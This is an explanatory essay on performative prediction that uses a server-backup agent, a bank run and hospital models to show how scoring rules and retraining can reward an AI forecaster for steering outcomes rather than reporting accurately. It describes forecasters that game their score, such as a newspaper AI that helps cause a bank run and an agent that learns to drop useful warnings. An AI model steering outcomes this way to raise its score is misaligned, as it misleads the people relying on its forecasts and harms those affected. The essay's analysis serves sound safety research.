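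They also tested whether simulated agents would keep their promise in a scenario the agents had not expected. The agents chose from eight actions and made declarations based on four known scenarios, then faced a fifth. Agents with a higher reward scale more often picked an action to which they had given some probability, even if another action would have suited them better. But they also included fewer actions in their declarations.

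Such a promise is worth making if it saves other people more than it costs to keep. Suppose, as before, that a lost folder costs $2,000 and a fresh backup costs $250. The agent can always restore the folder, but one time in five an urgent job comes up that it would otherwise do instead. If it forecasts a 0.8 chance of restoring the folder, the expected loss without a backup is $400, so the backup is worth paying for. If it forecasts 1 and keeps its word, nobody has to pay for the backup, but one time in five the urgent job has to wait. The promise is worth making if each delay costs less than $1,250, because a fifth of that is the $250 saved on the backup.

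If the delay costs between $1,250 and $2,000, the agent should not make the promise. If it has already made the promise, it should keep it, because by then there is no backup and breaking the promise would cost $2,000. If the delay costs $5,000, it should break the promise and let someone rebuild the folder. The developer therefore needs a reward strong enough to hold the agent to its forecast in ordinary cases, but not when doing so would cost too much. After a forecast of 1, the agent will restore the folder if doing so costs it less than w + λ.

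A direct reward for restoring the folder is simpler if people always want it back. The forecast reward has an advantage when restoring matters only to someone who relied on the forecast. If the agent states 0.1 and the engineer makes a separate backup, nobody needs the agent to restore anything, and a large fixed w would reward useless work. With λ(2q − 1), the reward for restoring is higher after a high forecast, as it should be, since an engineer may be relying on the agent to restore the folder. But the reward becomes negative after a low forecast, which gives the agent an incentive to leave the folder lost, and nobody wants that.

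Setting w equal to λ fixes this part of the problem, because a label of 1 is then worth

λ + λ(2q − 1) = 2λq

An agent gains 2λ by restoring the folder if it forecast 1, but gains nothing either way if it forecast 0. After a low forecast, it may still leave the folder lost, but it has no reason to clear the backup store.

The agent also has to be able to make its forecast come true. If it states 1 and the store holds only damaged files, it loses λ unless it can get a label of 1 some other way. If the check only looks for a folder with the right name, an empty folder is enough to get that label.

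## When people or other systems react to the forecast

If a person or system reads the agent's forecast and acts on it, the forecast can affect whether a deleted folder can be recovered, even if the agent never touches the folder again. On the server, the reader could be an administrator who decides whether to keep old backups, an automatic approval step that orders a snapshot (a saved copy of the disk) when the forecast is low, or another part of the agent that decides how long to search for a copy. If f(q) is the chance that the deletion is reversible once the reader has reacted to a forecast of q, then the forecast is accurate when f(q) = q.

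If nobody reacts, f(q) is the same for every q. If an engineer searches the backup store more thoroughly after a high forecast, f rises with q. If low forecasts prompt people to make backups, f falls as q rises. How steeply f rises or falls depends partly on what else the readers know. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, argues that forecasts are most likely to fulfil themselves when no other signal, such as a poll or an expert consensus, competes with them. By the same reasoning, an engineer who tests the backups every week will probably react less to the agent's forecast than one who has no other information.

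### When no forecast is accurate

Suppose staff take a snapshot whenever the forecast is below 0.5, which makes the deletion certainly reversible. Otherwise they do nothing, and the chance is 0.2. As with the backup threshold in the first section, no forecast can then be accurate. The agent still has to state something, and the Brier score ranks its options:

| Forecast | What staff do | True chance | Average penalty |
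|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Take a snapshot | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.49 | Take a snapshot | 1 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | Nothing | 0.2 | 0.52 |

A forecast of 0.2 is a useful warning because it gives the chance of recovery without a snapshot and prompts staff to take one, but it has the highest penalty in the table. The best-scoring forecast is 0.5, after which staff do nothing and lose the folder four times in five. A forecast of 0.49 would save every folder with a penalty only 0.01 higher, so with λ = 1 a direct reversibility reward of 0.013 is enough to make the agent prefer it.

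Boeken and colleagues describe the same problem in public health. Suppose policy makers order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, and distancing always keeps cases low. A high forecast then leads to few cases, and a low forecast leads to many. Separate forecasts for what happens with and without distancing would both be accurate, because neither depends on what the policy makers decide.

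The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions make accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible in general. Herbert Simon, like Grunberg and Modigliani, replied in 1954 that an accurate forecast exists if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in how people react. The server's staff could react this way by deciding at random whether to take a snapshot. If they took one with probability 1 − q, where q is the forecast chance of recovery, the actual chance would be 1 − 0.8q, and a forecast of about 0.56 would be accurate.

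The agent could instead choose at random between two forecasts. If it states 0.49 three times in eight and 0.5 the rest of the time, the folder comes back half the time, which is close to what the agent forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an efficient algorithm can find a randomised forecaster that passes a wide range of calibration tests, however abruptly people react. But on the server, a check that looked at each forecast separately would show that the folder always came back after a 0.49 and only a fifth of the time after a 0.5. The paper also shows that a forecaster can pass the tests while its forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes.

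### When every forecast is accurate

Hilary Greaves described the opposite case in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). A man is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence (degree of belief) that he will make it is x, his chance of making it is also x. Every credence is therefore accurate, and the question is whether he has any reason to hold one rather than another.

Neither accuracy nor expected score settles which credence the leaper should have. If he counts the effect of his credence x on the leap, his expected Brier penalty is x(1 − x), which is zero at both 0 and 1, so being certain of failure scores as well as being certain of success. If he instead treats his chance of success as fixed, the credence with the best expected score is the one he already has. Greaves compared rules of both kinds, and Oesterheld and colleagues link the first to forecasters who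 maximise their score and the second to forecasters who end up at an accurate forecast.

He has a practical reason to choose 1, since he wants to reach the other side. Wanting this isn't evidence that he will succeed, although the belief that he will would be true once he held it. An agent on the server is in the same position if an engineer's effort makes f(q) equal to q. With no direct reversibility reward, forecasts of 0 and 1 tie, and any other small difference in the reward decides between them. The agent states 1 if there is a slight preference for recovering the folder, or 0 if there is a slight saving from leaving it lost.

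Another approach is to take the choice of forecast away from the forecaster. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes that an AI system should answer with a range of probabilities, picked by a rule its designers fix in advance. In one example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true if announced, and without any forecast the chance is 0.4. If the system started from 0.4 and repeatedly replaced its answer with the chance that answer would produce, it would drift down to 0.1. The basic rule reports the interval between those two values, 0.1 to 0.4. This assumes that a range never provokes a reaction outside those that its individual values would provoke. A second rule also includes every accurate single forecast, which widens the range to between 0.1 and 0.9.

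For the leaper, the basic rule gives a single number, the chance he would have had if he had formed no opinion. The second rule gives the whole range from 0 to 1, which doesn't help him. The width of the range would matter for the server too. With the figures from the first section, a backup is worth taking whenever the chance of recovery is below 0.875, so a range of 0.1 to 0.4 would settle whether to take one, but a range of 0.1 to 0.9 would not. The designers still have to choose between the rules, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision.

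### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate

Most reactions fall somewhere between these two extremes, and many have exactly one accurate forecast. There is always exactly one if f has no jumps and its slope stays between −L and L for some L below 1. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a proper scoring rule usually does not lead the agent to that forecast. In their model, the forecaster knows f, but the person paying for the forecast does not. The forecaster states the performatively optimal forecast, which is the one that earns the highest average score once the forecast's effect on the outcome is counted.

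Suppose the accurate forecast on the server is 0.3, and each point that the agent adds to its forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points:

f(q) = 0.3 + 0.2(q − 0.3)

If the agent states 0.3, its average Brier penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it states 0.29, the true chance falls to 0.298, so the forecast is off by 0.008. This error adds 0.008², or about 0.00006, to the penalty. But the outcome is also slightly easier to predict, which reduces the penalty by 0.0008, about twelve times as much.

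The penalty for misstating grows with the square of the error, so the agent eventually stops lowering its forecast. Its average penalty is lowest, at 0.2073, when it states about 0.233 and the true chance is about 0.287. If the accurate forecast is 0.1 and the slope is still 0.2, the penalty would be lowest at a forecast below zero, so the agent states 0 and the true chance is 0.08.

The outcome is hardest to predict when its chance is one half, so the agent gains by moving the true chance away from there. When f rises with q, it does this by moving its forecast in the same direction. For a straight line with slope α between 0 and 0.5 and an accurate forecast of q*, the best-scoring forecast under the Brier score is given by

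q − ½ = (q* − ½) × (1 − α)/(1 − 2α)

unless the result falls below 0 or above 1, in which case the agent states 0 or 1. With α = 0.2, the forecast ends up a third further from one half than the accurate one. At a slope of 0.5 or more, the agent always states 0 or 1, unless the accurate forecast is exactly one half. For example, with a slope of 0.5 and an accurate forecast of 0.45, it states 0 while the true chance is 0.225.

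If f falls as q rises, the agent has to move its forecast the other way. The careful administrator in the first section gave the server a chance of 0.95 − 0.5q, so the accurate forecast is about 0.63. The best-scoring forecast is 0.60, because moving the forecast toward one half pushes the true chance away from it, to 0.65.

The same reasoning works for other scoring rules. As before, G(q) is an honest forecaster's average score when the true chance is q. The average score for stating q when the true chance is f(q) is

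G(q) + G′(q)(f(q) − q)

and its slope is

G″(q)(f(q) − q) + f′(q)G′(q)

The first term is zero at an accurate forecast. The second is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome, or if G is flat at that point, which for the Brier score means at one half. Otherwise the agent can raise its score by moving its forecast slightly in one direction. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no accurate forecast strictly between 0 and 1 gets the best score.

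They also proved that every strictly proper scoring rule can fail in this way, even when only one forecast is accurate. Their proof starts from a situation like the leaper's, where f(q) = q and every forecast is accurate. Because G is strictly convex, some other forecast always scores higher than the one we want the agent to give. They then pull f very slightly towards the forecast we want, which makes that forecast the only accurate one. The other forecast is now slightly wrong, but its score has hardly changed, so it still scores higher.

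The incentive can do serious harm when there are several accurate forecasts. In the bank-run example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true, the chance of a run is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

Under the Brier score, an accurate forecast of a bank run has an average penalty of 0.09 if it states 10% or 90%, and 0.24 if it states 60%. If a newspaper's AI announces that a run is certain, the announcement raises the chance of a run to 94.6%, and the AI's average penalty is 0.054, the lowest available. The AI therefore gets its best score by helping to cause a bank run, even though it could have made one unlikely by stating 10%.

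### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues also put a limit on the error. For a yes-or-no outcome, the best-scoring forecast satisfies

|q − f(q)| ≤ |f′(q)| × |G′(q)| / G″(q)

f′(q) measures how strongly people react to a small change in the forecast. G′(q), the extra score for a label of 1, measures how much the agent gains by shifting the outcome. G″(q), the curvature of G, determines how much a small misstatement lowers the expected score. The error can be large if people react strongly, if one label scores much higher than the other, or if the scoring rule penalizes small errors only slightly.

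Under the Brier score, the right-hand side becomes |f′(q)| × |q − ½|. In the first server example this is 0.2 × 0.267 = 0.053, which equals the gap between 0.233 and 0.287. If the slope of f is always between −L and L, the error is at most L/2. If L is also below 1, the best-scoring forecast is at most L/(2(1 − L)) away from the accurate one.

For the logarithmic score, the limit on the error is about 0.22L, less than half as large. With a slope of 0.2, the two scores compare as follows:

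| Accurate forecast | Brier: stated | Brier: true chance | Logarithmic: stated | Logarithmic: true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.061 | 0.092 |
| 0.3 | 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.248 | 0.290 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.752 | 0.710 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.920 | 0.939 | 0.908 |

The logarithmic score, which gave agents more reason to choose certain failure, does better here because it sets no limit on the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. An agent trained on it should not forecast 0 when the true chance is 0.08. But a forecast of 0.061 is still a third too low when the true chance is 0.092.

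A direct reversibility reward doesn't restore accuracy either, because the agent can raise the chance of recovery by stating a higher forecast. Suppose the agent is scored with the Brier score and w = λ, the weight that kept it from favouring irreversible actions. When the accurate forecast is 0.3, the agent states 0.4, and the true chance becomes 0.32. The two incentives cancel only if w = λ(1 − 2q*), which is 0.4λ when the accurate forecast is 0.3 and 0.8λ when it is 0.1. A developer would therefore have to know the accurate forecast already to set the right weight.

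### Scoring rules built to force accuracy

A scoring rule keeps the error small if G′ is always small compared with G″, and such rules exist for yes-or-no outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues used an exponential function such as G′(q) = e^(kq), for which G″ is k times G′. The error is then at most L/k, so a developer who knows how strongly people can react can make it as small as they like by choosing a large enough k.

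However, the resulting rule is hard to use. Suppose L is 0.2 and the developer will accept an error of 0.01, so k has to be 20. The penalty for a given misstatement then grows as e^(20q). A misstatement that costs one cent when the true chance is 0.1 would cost about $89,000 when the true chance is 0.9. An AI model trained on such a rule might learn to forecast high probabilities well and low ones badly, and on the server the low ones matter at least as much. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under any rule that guarantees a small error, the stakes must vary enormously between probabilities, even within the range from 1/4 to 3/4, and that this variation grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

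Such a rule also makes the agent prefer some accurate forecasts over others. With G′(q) = e^(kq), it favours the highest accurate forecast, and with the mirror image of that rule it favours the lowest. This could be useful if the developer knows which outcome is better. Under the mirrored rule, the newspaper's AI would forecast about a 10% chance of the bank run.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every possible reaction of a given strength. The server has three outcomes if the label distinguishes full recovery, partial recovery and loss. A forecast is then a point in a triangle, and contour lines connect the points where honest forecasts have the same average score, G. An agent can move its forecast along a contour without changing G. If people react to that movement in a way that makes the outcome easier to predict, the agent gets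 a better score. A forecast for a yes-or-no label can only move up or down, so it has no contour to follow.

The unavoidable error shrinks in proportion to L when L is small. The constant in the proof is only about 0.013, so for weak reactions the theorem rules out perfect accuracy but doesn't show that errors must be large. It also concerns a worst-case reaction, designed to exploit whichever scoring rule the developer chose. Even so, the theorem is a reason to score the server agent on a single yes-or-no label where that is enough.

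### How often it happens in simulations

To see how large the errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the Brier score and straight-line reactions. They varied the slope from 0 to 1 for two outcomes and looked for the accurate forecast that led to the worst error. Up to a slope of 0.5, the worst error was as large as their limit allows, reaching 0.25. It fell at higher slopes because f gets closer to the leaper's case, where every forecast is accurate.

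They also generated 1,000 random reactions with five possible outcomes and dropped 52 that took more than two minutes to solve. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the stated and true probabilities, was 0.100, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Half the errors were below 0.076, but a quarter were above 0.138. The average distance from the best-scoring forecast to the accurate one was larger, at 0.152.

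The error correlated fairly weakly with the strength of the reaction (0.31). It correlated more strongly with how far the accurate forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal probability (0.41). This fits the two-outcome case, where the agent has no reason to misstate an accurate forecast of 0.5 but often has a strong reason to misstate one of 0.1.

These figures describe randomly generated reactions, and nobody has shown that engineers or approval software react in similar ways. The simulated forecaster also knows exactly how people will react. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation in a simpler two-outcome model, but that result also came from theory and numerical simulation.

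Training can reinforce whichever forecasts score well, even if the agent does not understand how people or other systems react to them. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, pushes a model towards the best-scoring forecast, whereas repeatedly fitting the forecast to the recorded labels can lead to an accurate one.

An agent would learn to misstate its forecasts faster if it gained more by doing so. In the example with an accurate forecast of 0.3, stating 0.233 lowers the average penalty by only 0.0027, while individual penalties range from about 0.05 to 0.59. The agent would need roughly 13,000 labelled deletions with each forecast before the difference in average penalty was even as large as its standard error, and few developers will have that many test restores. The snapshot rule with a threshold at 0.5 is much easier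 to learn from, because every forecast of 0.2 brings a penalty of 0.64 and every forecast of 0.5 a penalty of 0.25. An agent that tries both could learn to stop giving the warning after a handful of deletions.

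## What repeated training settles on

A developer who doesn't want to reward steering can leave the forecast score out of the agent's reward. The developer fits a forecaster to the logged labels, lets the agent act on the forecasts, logs the new labels and fits the forecaster again. The agent's actions earn no reward for accuracy, but training can still settle on a forecast that leads the agent to lose almost every folder it deletes.

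Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out the standard theory of such loops and called the procedure repeated risk minimization. As before, f(q) is the chance that the label is 1 after a forecast of q. Under the Brier score, the single forecast that best fits a batch of labels is their average, so with plenty of labels, a round of training that starts with a forecast of q ends with f(q). In the earlier example with f(q) = 0.3 + 0.2(q − 0.3), training that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.36, then 0.312, then 0.302. After four rounds, it is within 0.001 of the accurate forecast, 0.3.

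Write B(q, r) for the average Brier penalty of a forecast q on the labels that come in while the agent uses a forecast r:

B(q, r) = (q − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r))

A forecast r is performatively stable if no other forecast q has a lower B(q, r), so refitting to the labels that r produces gives r again. A forecast q is performatively optimal if it has the lowest B(q, q), where each forecast is scored on the labels it would produce. In the example, 0.3 is stable and 0.233 is optimal. Treutlein and Hudson show that under any strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the accurate ones.

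Stability is easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to check stability, a developer only has to refit the model to the data it produced and see whether it changes, whereas checking optimality means comparing the model with every other model on the data each would produce.

### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes by a given amount. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the penalty can change, and γ is the penalty's minimum upward curvature. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

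For a single forecast under the Brier score, β and γ are both 2, and ε is the largest absolute slope of f. The condition then requires the slope to stay between −L and L for some L below 1. This condition also guaranteed a single accurate forecast in the previous section.

Retraining can fail if any of these conditions is missing. One condition is that the penalty is curved. Suppose the developer instead scores forecasts by the absolute difference between forecast and label, and f(q) = 0.6 − 0.4q. After a forecast of 0, the folder comes back 60% of the time, so the best-scoring forecast is 1. After a forecast of 1, it comes back 20% of the time, so the best-scoring forecast is 0. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, even though the reaction is mild. With the Brier score, it would settle at about 0.43.

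A jump in f can also stop retraining from settling. In the earlier example, staff took a snapshot whenever the forecast was below 0.5. If the forecast is 0.2, they take snapshots, every label is 1, and the refitted forecast is 1. Staff then take no snapshots and lose four folders in five, so the next refit returns the forecast to 0.2 and the cycle repeats.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that many algorithms that learn from data as it arrives reach a randomised form of stability without these conditions. These algorithms may have to deploy many models to reach it, according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026).

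### Two stable forecasts

Suppose the agent tries to restore a deleted folder only if the forecast is at least 0.5, because an attempt takes time away from other work. Its attempts succeed 90% of the time. Without an attempt, 5% of folders still come back, perhaps because a colleague has a copy. So f(q) is 0.9 for forecasts of 0.5 or more and 0.05 for lower ones.

If training starts from a forecast of 0.6, the agent tries every time, 90% of the labels are 1, and the forecast moves to 0.9 and stays there. If it starts from 0.4, the agent never tries, and the forecast moves to 0.05 and stays there.

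| | Training starts at 0.6 | Training starts at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Final forecast | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Agent tries to restore | Always | Never |
| Folders restored per 100 | 90 | 5 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Average Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.0475 |

Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so comparing forecasts with labels cannot reveal that the second agent loses 85 more folders in every hundred, or $170,000 at the earlier price of $2,000 per folder. Comparing the Brier penalties is misleading because it favours the second agent. A forecaster that seeks the best score would also choose 0.05, which is both stable and optimal here.

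The trap requires only a cutoff in the agent's decision rule and labels that depend on the agent's actions. It does not depend on a reward for accuracy, unlike the trap in which a forecast of 0 made restoring a folder unprofitable.

The starting forecast might come from the log of an older agent that rarely tried to restore anything. When there are few labels, chance can also move the forecast across the cutoff. Suppose the developer refits to only the last five deletions. An agent that always tries will restore two or fewer of the five about 0.86% of the time, which pushes the forecast below 0.5. An agent that never tries will see three or more come back only about 0.12% of the time. Over a very long run, the forecast would be below 0.5, the wrong side of the cutoff, in about 88% of rounds. With batches of 20, either switch has a chance of less than one in a million per round, so in practice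 the agent would keep doing whatever it did at the start.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a way to measure a forecast's influence from two rounds of retraining, provided that the outcome changes linearly with the forecast and this relationship stays the same over time. In the first example, the forecasts 0.6, 0.36 and 0.312 change by −0.24 and then by −0.048. The ratio of these changes gives a slope of 0.2, which the developer can use to calculate the stable forecast, 0.3, without more retraining. In the example with the cutoff, the forecasts are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, so the ratio is zero, and a developer who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the forecast has no influence.

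Hardt also studies strong feedback, such as a video platform that promotes the videos it expects people to watch longest. Predictions can then grow without limit, but a penalty δ on large predictions makes retraining converge. The resulting predictions are proportional to the quality of the videos, which is enough to rank them. On the server, the penalty would divide each refitted forecast by 1 + δ, so any δ above 0.8 would pull the forecast of 0.9 below the cutoff and the agent would stop trying.

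Mixing in labels that do not depend on the forecast is more promising. Hardt analyses a similar mixture for language models that train partly on real text and partly on their own output. Suppose a share m of the server's labels comes from engineers who always attempt the restore and succeed 90% of the time. A forecast that starts at 0.05 would rise to 0.05 + 0.85m after a refit, so m must be at least 53% for the forecast to pass the cutoff. With a smaller share, the forecast rises but the agent still doesn't attempt the restore.

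*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes performative stability as a meaningful target both for policy-making and for language models that learn from their own feedback. Stability ends the cycle of refitting, but in the server case it is no reason to trust a forecast, because forecasts of 0.05 and 0.9 are both stable.

### Accurate models that do harm

Hospitals can face the same problem when they use a prediction to decide whom to treat. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues give a hypothetical example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). A medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, those with slow-growing tumours.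 But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most. More of them die early, as the model predicted.

Such a model is often judged by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher predicted probability of survival to a patient who survives than to one who dies. In the example, the AUC rises after the centre starts using the model because the gap in survival between the two groups widens. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when this happens, assuming two groups of patients and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. In their simulations, the AUC of harmful models could rise by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. These results are theoretical and have not been measured in hospitals.

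An agent on the server could look equally impressive. Suppose it handles two kinds of folder that are equally easy to restore, but a small first sample gives one kind a forecast of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Retraining moves these to 0.9 and 0.05. If the two kinds are equally common, the forecaster now has an AUC of about 0.93, although it would be 0.5 if the agent tried to restore both kinds. The AUC is high only because the agent treats the two kinds differently, so it is not evidence that one kind is harder to restore.

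A model's AUC can fall because the model is helping patients. If a hospital gives extra treatment to patients the model predicts will do poorly, and the treatment works, their outcomes become harder to tell apart from everyone else's. A developer who withdrew the model because its AUC had dropped would then be taking away that benefit.

A developer can get a warning from calibration by checking the same model before and after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated only if, for every group, the treatment stays the same or the change makes no difference. A model that passes both checks has therefore not improved outcomes. Suppose the server's previous agent always tried to restore folders and succeeded with 90% of them. A forecast of 0.4 is miscalibrated on the old log and on the first new log, where only 5% were restored. Retraining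 then lowers the forecast to 0.05, which removes the mismatch from the latest data.

The developer therefore needs to compare how many folders come back, as well as how accurate the forecasts are. Because other things may change at the same time, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly selected caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. A company could do the same with its server teams.

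Perdomo, whose algorithm can make calibrated forecasts however people react, also proves that a forecaster that passes his calibration tests is stable for yes-or-no outcomes. A stable forecaster can still be a poor one. In his example, when the forecast is 0.5 or lower, the chance of the outcome is 0.01 above it, and when the forecast is higher than 0.5, the chance is 0.01 below it. A forecaster that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but its average penalty is about 0.25, the worst available, while a forecast of 0 or 1 has a penalty of only 0.01.

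If the outcome in this example were a restored folder, forecasts of 0 and 1 would get the same score, but the first would lose 99 folders in a hundred and the second would save 99. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, propose minimizing the penalty while accounting for the forecast's effect on outcomes, because stable models can be far from optimal. This is good advice if the penalty measures what the developer cares about, but on the server with the cutoff, it would select the forecast of 0.05. Adding a direct reward w for reversibility changes the choice to 0.9 if w is above 0.05λ, because the extra restores are then worth more than the difference in Brier penalty.

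### Whether training counts the effect on the outcome

Whether training teaches the agent to steer the outcome depends on credit assignment, meaning what the update treats as a result of the forecast. The slope of the average score from the previous section has two terms. The first is the agent's gain from moving its forecast closer to the truth while the outcome stays fixed. The second, f′(q)G′(q), is its gain from changing the outcome. At the accurate forecast of 0.3 in the smooth example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08. An update that follows both terms therefore lowers the forecast, while one that omits the second term leaves it at 0.3.

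Treutlein and Hudson describe leaving out the second term as a stop-gradient, an instruction that makes the training software treat a quantity as a constant. Ordinary training on logged labels does this automatically, because each label is stored as a 0 or a 1, with nothing connecting it to the forecast that helped to produce it.

Policy-gradient training restores the connection, because it makes high-scoring forecasts more likely and the score already reflects whatever the forecast did to the label. The same is true of a method that learns the average score for each possible forecast and then picks the highest. With the cutoff at 0.5 and a start at 0.6, the main procedures would tend to end up here:

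| Training procedure | Credits the effect on the label | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting to the latest labels | No | 0.9 |
| Small steps towards each logged label | No | 0.9 |
| Policy gradient that tries forecasts on both sides of 0.5 | Yes | 0.05 |
| Learning the average score of every forecast | Yes | 0.05 |
| Keeping the best-scoring of many varied models | Yes | 0.05 |

Small steps are also steadier than full refits. If f(q) = 1 − q, repeated full refits starting at 0.2 alternate between 0.8 and 0.2, while small enough steps settle at 0.5.

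Damani and colleagues saw the same contrast in a language model, which learned to answer wrongly when its whole output was trained on the Brier score alone, but not when the answer was excluded from that training.

With credit blocked, the server agent still ends up at 0.05 if it starts at 0.4. Treutlein and Hudson prefer such forecasters because they report what they believe and do not choose among accurate forecasts to get a better score. Which accurate forecast they reach depends on where training started and the details of the method.

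### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether changing the training method could make a model start steering even if the scoring rule stayed the same. It calls an incentive hidden if steering would improve the score but the training method does not lead the model to steer. The experiments are old and used tiny models, but they show clearly how a model can come to act on such an incentive.

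In one test, a model had to predict two random numbers, both of which average zero. Forecasting more than 0.5 for one was a mistake, but it made the other easier to predict at the next step. Models given only ordinary gradient training passed by forecasting zero for both. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, models often learned to make the mistake, because those that had made it were scoring better by the time they were compared.

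In another test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lost it half a point in the current round and gained it a full point in the next. The designers wanted an agent that optimized only for the current round, so it should never have cooperated. Agents from ordinary training again passed the test, but agents from population-based training often failed.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also failed in three of five runs without competition between models, with the agent cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The agent mostly repeated its previous action, so it usually cooperated in rounds where the reward was already higher because it had cooperated before. It therefore estimated cooperation to be about as valuable as defection, even though it ignored future rewards.

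To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues moved the models between copies of the environment, so that one model's steering benefited another. This brought steering close to its normal level in both tests, with some exceptions when the population was small. Moving the models did not work in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training predicted users' clicks more accurately, but also changed users' interests and drove some types of user away faster.

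A developer can create the same pressure on the server without a special training method. Suppose several versions of the agent are in use, some at 0.9 and some at 0.05, and the developer keeps whichever has the lowest Brier penalty. The difference in expected penalty, 0.0425, equals its standard error after about 50 deletions per version and is twice its standard error after about 200. That is far fewer than the 13,000 or so that an agent needed to learn the slight misstatement in the smooth example. Choosing between versions this way restores the credit, even if the training of every version blocked it.

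Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which steering could arise even if nobody runs a gradient through the forecast's effect on the outcome:

- The model searches over possible forecasts and picks one by its expected score, either by design or because it learned to.
- Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as population-based training or competition between companies.
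- The model trains only on historical data and then steers when it meets a situation in which it knows its forecasts have an effect.
- Developers build a powerful model by some method that does not use gradient updates at all.

The experiments by Krueger and colleagues are evidence for selection among models. The route through historical data is harder to test in advance, because new forecasts cannot change old labels. On such data, a model that outputs its actual estimate of the risk and one that outputs whatever forecast will score best give identical forecasts, so training cannot distinguish them. The forecasts may differ only once the agent starts acting on them.

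### Is blocking credit enough?

Some people who work on forecasting systems think careful credit assignment solves the problem. If a forecast can never influence the labels that train the model, training never rewards a self-fulfilling forecast. Others reply that a capable enough model could find such forecasts without being rewarded for them. It might have information that an agent will read its forecast and will try to restore folders only if the forecast is 0.5 or higher. It could then predict that both 0.9 and 0.05 would come true if given as the forecast, and it would still have to output some number.

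*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for building AI systems that only predict, but it accepts that even such a system in effect chooses among forecasts when several would each be correct once made. The choice is harmless if the system has no preference among them, but a system that aimed for long-run accuracy might choose forecasts that make the world more predictable.

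*Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a powerful predictor would choose the accurate forecast that was easiest to get right, but a later correction withdrew this argument. Suppose a model makes prediction A 70% of the time and prediction B 30% of the time, and each comes true when made. The data will then contain 70% A and 30% B, so the model's probabilities already match it. Training may improve the model's detailed predictions in both cases, but it does not push the model toward B, even if B is easier to predict. The correction applies to training that fits a model to its data, but not to cases where a developer keeps the best-scoring version or the model has learned to search for high scores.

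*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) goes further than a stop-gradient by requiring training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that training depends only on a fixed dataset and the model's starting assumptions. The results of the model's forecasts cannot enter the current training run, and developers cannot use them to choose between saved versions of the model. This would rule out the selection by Brier score described above.

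Their answer to the worry about a model with goals of its own is a bound on probability:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, before training has favoured any of them. C is how much training can raise that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training doesn't use the consequences that would steer it toward such predictors. Both claims are assumptions, since nobody has yet measured R or C in real systems.

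The bound does not help much with the server. The folders are lost under a forecast of 0.05 without any error, so an argument that coordinated errors are rare does not apply. The design also lets developers record the results of forecasts as ordinary observations in a larger dataset for a later training run. If they record only that the folder never came back, and not that the agent never tried, the model trained in that run can learn the same low forecast.

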